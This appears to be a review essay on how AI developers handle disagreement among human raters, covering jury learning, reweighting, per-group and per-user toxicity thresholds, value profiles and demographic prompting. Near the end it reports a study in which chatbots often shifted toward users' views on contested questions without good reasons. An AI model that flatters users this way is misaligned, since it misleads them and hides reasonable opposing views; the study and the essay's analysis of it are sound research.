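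Two other studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about soft labels. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, the share of implicit arguments that a classifier found rose from 61% to 71% with soft labels, though the researchers say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raters' disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* found that for sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels and individual ratings mostly changed which comments a model and the raters agreed on, rather than how closely they agreed overall.

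### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted votes count. Its model predicts a rater's score from the text of the comment, the demographic groups the rater belongs to, and how the rater differs from others in those groups. The developer specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men of specified races. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores, and repeats this with many juries to reach a stable verdict.

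The jury learning study used the social media comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected. On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model's predictions missed Black raters' scores by 1.12 points on average and White raters' scores by 0.87. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. Part of the improvement was inevitable, because the ordinary model makes one prediction per comment and can't match five raters who disagree.

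Using only a rater's groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding what the model had learned about the individual reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement, which fits the finding that people within a group disagree a great deal.

When 18 content moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform, they gave non-White people 2.9 times their share of the dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. Allocating seats doesn't by itself prevent the problem with panels of three, since ten other jurors can still outvote two Black jurors. But the developer has to choose openly how many seats each group gets, and can give Black jurors more when a comment is about race.

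Jury learning classifies existing text. To train a chatbot with it, a developer would have to use the jury's verdict as a reward or to label preference pairs, which Gordon and colleagues did not test. The survey by Ali and colleagues would also provide little data for it, with a quarter as many ratings per person as the original jury learning data and 138 Black raters instead of well over a thousand. The model would therefore have to predict each rater's judgments mostly from other people's ratings. Gordon and colleagues warn that relying too much on this can erase the views of small groups while giving a developer false confidence that the system represents them.

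## What can be done with the differences

Developers can change the raters, train separate models for groups or individuals, describe a group in the prompt, or adjust a finished model's answers for each user. Demographic labels add little to most of these methods. A person's own past ratings help much more, but they take time to collect, and developers still have to decide whose judgment should count when people disagree.

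### Balancing the rater pool

The simplest remedy is to recruit raters in the same proportions as the population the model will serve. If recruitment falls short, the developer can weight the ratings. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. HUMAINE, which compares language models by people's votes, weights the votes using census figures. In training, the weight would multiply the loss on each preference pair, so that a pair rated by someone from an underrepresented group changes the model more.

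In the survey by Ali and colleagues, 19% of raters were conservative. If conservatives were 35% of the population, weighting the sample to match would count each conservative's ratings 1.84 times and everyone else's 0.80 times. Suppose 45.9% of conservatives and 40% of the others call a response emotionally aware. Weighting would then raise the overall figure from 41.1% to 42.1%. Balancing changes little when groups differ this little on average, though it could matter for particular responses on which they differ sharply.

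Weighting also can't replace missing people. Only 46 of the 1,095 raters were over 60. If that age group were 30% of the population, each of the 46 would count as about seven people, and the weighted results would be only as precise as those from about 410 equally weighted raters. The 46 may also be unusual for their age, since they do paid surveys online.

Money might be better spent on more raters per response. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each of 200 comments. The share of raters calling a comment toxic was within 10% of its final value for 37% of comments after two ratings and for 78% after five. The final value includes those first ratings, so these figures somewhat overstate how quickly the share settles. The survey by Ali and colleagues had about three raters per response.

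### A separate model for each group

A developer could train a separate model on each group's ratings and give users the model for their group. Ali and colleagues trained such models but did not test whether people preferred their own group's model.

Kumar and colleagues tested a version of the idea that needs far fewer resources, using Perspective, a Google classifier that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, from 0 to 1. A filter can remove comments that score above a chosen threshold. The team looked for the best threshold for the whole sample, then for each demographic group and for each person. They measured accuracy by how often the filter's decision matched what people said they personally wanted to see.

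| Thresholds set by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 37% |
| Race | 36% |
| Politics | 37% |
| LGBTQ status | 37% |
| Parenthood | 39% |
| Sex | 40% |
| Religion | 41% |
| Age | 44% |
| Individual | 68% |

The reported relative gain from group thresholds is 0 to 20.6%, although the same paper's figures include a loss of 2.7% for race. LGBTQ people differed from others in their ratings more than most groups did, but a separate threshold for them produced no improvement.

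All the group figures are poor. Only 35% of the comments that the shared threshold removed were unwanted. Together with the accuracy of 37%, this implies that a filter that removed nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time, so even the age thresholds probably did worse than no filter. Accuracy was low partly because the researchers chose thresholds for their F1 score, which rewards catching unwanted comments.

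Separate models also become impractical once groups overlap. Occhipinti and colleagues' categories of sex, age, race and education give 144 combinations, so a survey of 1,095 people would have fewer than eight raters in each on average. A developer who trains on one characteristic at a time avoids such small groups, but then has to decide whether a Black conservative woman gets the model for Black users, for conservatives or for women.

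### Learning from individuals

Individual thresholds raised the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' filter from 37% to 68%. The researchers call this an 86% improvement, and in one place "over twofold", which is too high. Most of the gain came from the filter's low initial accuracy, since removing nothing would have achieved roughly 60%. They also chose each person's threshold using the 20 comments that person had rated, and appear to have measured accuracy on the same 20. Anyone who objected to none of those comments automatically got a threshold that removed nothing, which would then score perfectly.

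Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Beyond Demographics*, which tests whether a model can learn how demographics affect ratings. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and chatbot safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict each person's rating of each text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, sex, race and education), an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

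Demographics somewhat improved the model's predictions of how known raters would score new texts. Each rater's identifying number helped much more, and adding demographics to it made no further difference. Demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone in predicting the scores of new raters.

The researchers then worked out why demographics had helped with known raters. Most of the gain was for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, such as the only Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individual raters and learned how each of them rated.

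This is compatible with real differences between groups. The average gap between Black and White raters in POPQUORN, which supplied the offensiveness ratings, is modest and would change few individual predictions. The training data for that task also included only 183 people, so the model had few Black raters to learn the gap from. The study had no information on raters' politics. Not all studies agree, either. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse.

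An identifying number is useless for a new user, but a few of that user's ratings are not. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings. To compare it with other kinds of information, they measured how much each one reduced the prediction loss:

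$$\text{usable information} = L(\text{text}) - L(\text{text} + \text{information about the rater})$$

The loss $L$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rating the rater chose. If a typical $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, a gain of 0.18.

On the four largest datasets, the raw ratings were the most informative, and the written profiles kept more than 70% of their information. Demographics added little except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predicted answers well. That exception matters for the political difference in emotional awareness, because some of the responses Ali and colleagues used imitated a Republican voter.

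The profiles can also sort people into groups. In the larger part of DICES, the collection of provocative chatbot conversations, Sorensen and colleagues found that two groups preserved 60% of the usable information. One group was highly tolerant of offensive language, and the other reacted strongly to negativity and possible harm. When they used four groups, each had a similar demographic mix. In the political survey, the groups largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no access to demographics. Comparing these groups with demographic ones is somewhat unfair, because the method needs ratings people have already given to assign them to a group, while a demographic label requires none.

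Li and colleagues tested personalization on their 0-to-100 ratings of potentially harmful prompts. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 more. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points. The error was 25.4 points when the model was given all participants' average ratings instead, hardly better than with no examples (26.3). With a value profile, the error was 23.3 points. Some of the improvement may come from learning which part of the scale a person tends to use rather than what they consider harmful.

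Few users would rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot, and a model that imitates someone's past ratings will also imitate the careless ones. A developer could instead infer preferences from ordinary conversations, but people may not want a company to infer their values. Sorensen and colleagues raise this concern and suggest that people could write their own profiles or correct the inferred ones.

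### Describing a group in the prompt

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group requires no new ratings or training. Two studies from 2026 show that this sometimes improves the model's agreement with people, but is least reliable for the groups it is supposed to represent.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five open models with every combination of the rater traits recorded in five datasets. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. For toxicity, four of the five models improved when the prompt mentioned one to three traits, and none did best with all eight. Mistral had the best result, rising from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and politics.

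Part of this pattern is probably chance. Eight traits give 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set, so the best short prompt had many more opportunities to score well by luck. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the 70 sets of four did not produce the best results for toxicity.

For politeness, four of the five models did best when given no demographic information. Adding the rater's race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101. For offensiveness, adding race improved one model's agreement, while adding age made several models worse. A developer would therefore have to test each trait with each model and task.

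An average improvement can also hide losses for smaller groups. Occhipinti and colleagues compared models' answers with each group's ratings. Among models tuned to follow instructions, naming the rater's group in the prompt improved the match for White raters and for men, but worsened it for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The match worsened most for ratings of offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black woman lowered its match with Black women by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step further from their real answers. Larger models did not benefit more from such prompts than smaller ones.

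The prompts mostly raised ratings, whichever group they named. The models already rated offensiveness too high, so raising it further usually reduced their agreement with human raters. For politeness, the models had rated emails at 0.38 on average while people gave 0.58, so higher ratings improved agreement, even with Asian raters, who gave lower politeness scores than average. An improvement in agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a group's point of view.

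The same models did benefit before instruction tuning, for every group. Instruction tuning may have taught them stereotypes, or made them act on stereotypes they had already learned. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, so the less encouraging results are the relevant ones.

### Adjusting toxicity for each user

In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of adapting a model to a user's tolerance for toxicity without retraining it. They used PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues that links each rating of a chatbot response to the person who gave it. Some methods changed the prompt, for example by adding a safety instruction and examples of the kind of toxicity the user disliked most. Others changed the model's choice of words as it wrote. The rest had the model write several responses and picked the one closest to the user's profile.

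The evaluation compared each new response with the one the user had rated highest for the same prompt. The error was the average difference between their Perspective scores in six categories, such as insults, profanity and threats. All seven methods reduced this error, by 28% to 47%.

Adding the instruction and examples reduced the error most, by 47%, but was among the methods least tailored to individual users. The reductions were hardly more concentrated on a user's own sensitive categories than chance would produce, and the method mostly made responses milder for everybody. It also gave the lowest score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Methods that steered the model's internal activity or penalised toxic words were more tailored to individual users and reduced the error by about 34%.

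The way the researchers estimated sensitivity is also questionable. For each category, a user's score was

$$s = \frac{\sum_r d_r\,t_r}{\sum_r d_r}, \qquad d_r = 1 - \frac{\text{rating}_r}{100}$$

where $t_r$ is Perspective's score for response $r$ and $d_r$ is how much the user disliked it. Suppose one user sees two responses with toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0.3 and rates both 50 out of 100. Toxicity made no difference to this person, but the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.2. Another user rates a response with a toxicity of 0.1 at 0 and a completely harmless one at 100. This user objected only to the toxic response and gets a sensitivity of 0.1. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may partly reflect what people happened to see.

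Lowering toxicity can also change the substance of an answer. When the original model was asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, its answer emphasised conquests, wars and violence. The answer adjusted for a user sensitive to attacks on identity emphasised compassion, tolerance and coexistence, and the error fell by 94.5%. Both answers are one-sided, and a user who wanted only a more respectful tone would also get a different account of the subject.

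Effects varied between racial groups, and one method, rewriting the user's prompt, made the match worse for mixed-race users. Because the groups differed in size and all these results depend on Perspective, they aren't evidence of a general pattern, but they are a reason to check such systems by group.

### Values, knowledge or error

The right remedy depends on why the ratings differ. Raters may want different things, one group may know something the others don't, or the survey may have measured their opinions badly.

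Differences in knowledge could explain the disagreement over the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree". Raters who didn't connect the phrase with the murder of Black Americans may have read the chatbot's cheerful reply as harmless. A developer could test this by explaining the reference to all the raters and asking them to rate the conversation again. If White raters then answered more like Black raters, the developer should add the explanation to the rating instructions or have people who understand such references rate the conversations that contain them. Counting all the original ratings equally would let raters who missed the reference outvote the others.

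Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ people may likewise notice abusive language that others miss. Their stricter ratings alone don't show this. People who considered religion very important were even stricter, and were particularly likely to label comments as profanity. Nearly everyone recognises a swear word, so that difference is probably about values. Better instructions can't resolve it, so the developer has to choose a standard or let users choose.

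A better survey can reduce measurement error. When Kumar and colleagues asked people in a pilot what they look for in a "toxic" post, about 60% mentioned insults, a third attacks on identity, and a tenth comments that were off-topic or unconstructive. People with different definitions may give a comment different scores even when they have the same opinion of it. Clear definitions with examples would make this less common, and asking some raters the same question twice would show how often their answers change. Training a separate model for each group would preserve these errors.

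A rating also doesn't show what the rater wants done. Thirty percent of Kumar and colleagues' participants thought none of the comments they read should be removed from the internet, including some who had called a comment "extremely toxic". A developer who wants to know whether people think a chatbot should avoid a certain kind of answer should ask them directly.

### Whose judgment should count

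When the ratings are accurate and everyone understands the text but people still disagree, one view is that everyone's judgment should count equally. Then no one has to prove that their opinion deserves special weight, and the developer has less room to favour people it agrees with. Ali and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend keeping every rating.

Giving every rater equal weight can leave a minority unprotected from text aimed at it. In the lynching example, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the response unsafe. If Black people were 12.6% of the raters, as in the survey by Ali and colleagues, and everyone else answered as the White raters did, only 40% would call it unsafe, and it would pass a majority vote. Black raters' answers would need 41% of the total weight to change that result.

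The argument for giving more weight to the people a text targets is that they bear most of the harm and may understand it best. But members of a group disagree a great deal, so the extra weight goes to whichever members the developer happened to recruit. Some texts, such as a religious condemnation of homosexuality, also set two groups against each other, and somebody has to decide which is the target. Stricter rules can also hurt the group if they suppress its dialect or the insults its members have reclaimed.

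A developer could protect minorities without asking anyone's race by blocking any response that, say, 30% of raters call unsafe. That would have caught the lynching response. It would also give a veto to any other 30%, including people who object to swearing or to African American English.

Others would rely on experts or written standards, with a fixed minimum that no vote or user setting can override. Written rules are predictable and open to criticism, and they can protect people who aren't part of the conversation. Diaconescu and colleagues favour personalization only within such limits. But a standard also reflects the judgment of the people who wrote it or supplied its examples. Perspective, which applies one standard to everyone, gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a toxicity score of 0.83, although none of Kumar and colleagues' raters found it toxic. Of 100 comments whose toxicity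 it most underrated compared with human raters, 39 attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ people.

The last view is that users should decide for themselves. A private conversation mostly affects the person having it, so nobody else needs to agree on how much swearing or sympathy that person should get. Sorensen and colleagues also argue, on grounds of fairness, that it may be easier to justify treating people according to values they endorse than according to the average of a group, because people can reflect on their values and revise them but don't choose their race or country of birth. An editable value profile would let them make those revisions.

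Users' choices can still affect other people, for example when someone asks for a racist message to send to a colleague. Many people also want their standards to apply to others. In Kumar and colleagues' study, when participants did not want to see a comment themselves, they said 70% of the time that nobody should be allowed to post it.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) raises a different objection. If a chatbot agrees with every user, its answers as a whole will contain a wide range of opinions, but each user will see only their own. The researchers argue that a model should point out when reasonable people disagree and change its position only for good reasons. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved towards the user's view on contested questions without giving such reasons. Both models are now old. The researchers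 also acknowledge that judging which reasons are "principled" requires a point of view.

This objection applies more to opinions than to tone. A user who asks for no swearing loses little, but one who asks for answers that fit their politics may never hear a good argument against their views. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe three meanings of pluralism from earlier work by Sorensen and others: presenting the whole range of reasonable views, adapting to a chosen set of values, and giving each view as often as the population holds it. Presenting the whole range suits a question about abortion or taxes, but it doesn't help a model decide whether to insult someone, because an answer can't be both insulting and polite.

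Letting users choose their own settings above a fixed minimum seems the most defensible arrangement for tone and emotional style, which mostly affect only the user. It is weaker for text about other people, who have a stake in the answer but can't change the settings. Someone still has to set the minimum, so this arrangement reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it.

### The risk of stereotyping

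Any system that adapts to a user's group assumes the user matches the group's average. The differences in the survey by Ali and colleagues are far too small to justify that. On the scale its regression used, a randomly chosen conservative would see more emotional awareness in a response than a randomly chosen liberal about 54% of the time, and a Black rater would see more than a White rater about 56% of the time. Group membership would therefore be a poor guide to how much emotional attention a user wants, even if these ratings reflected what people want from a chatbot.

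Models can also exaggerate the averages, as happened when Occhipinti and colleagues told models to rate offensiveness as women would. If a developer trained a new model on such answers instead of real women's, it would learn a difference that real people had not shown.

Demographic information is still useful for checking a system. Developers need to record raters' groups to discover that a filter misses abuse aimed at one group, or that a personalization method works badly for mixed-race users. These checks compare results across many people, so they don't require assumptions about what any individual wants.
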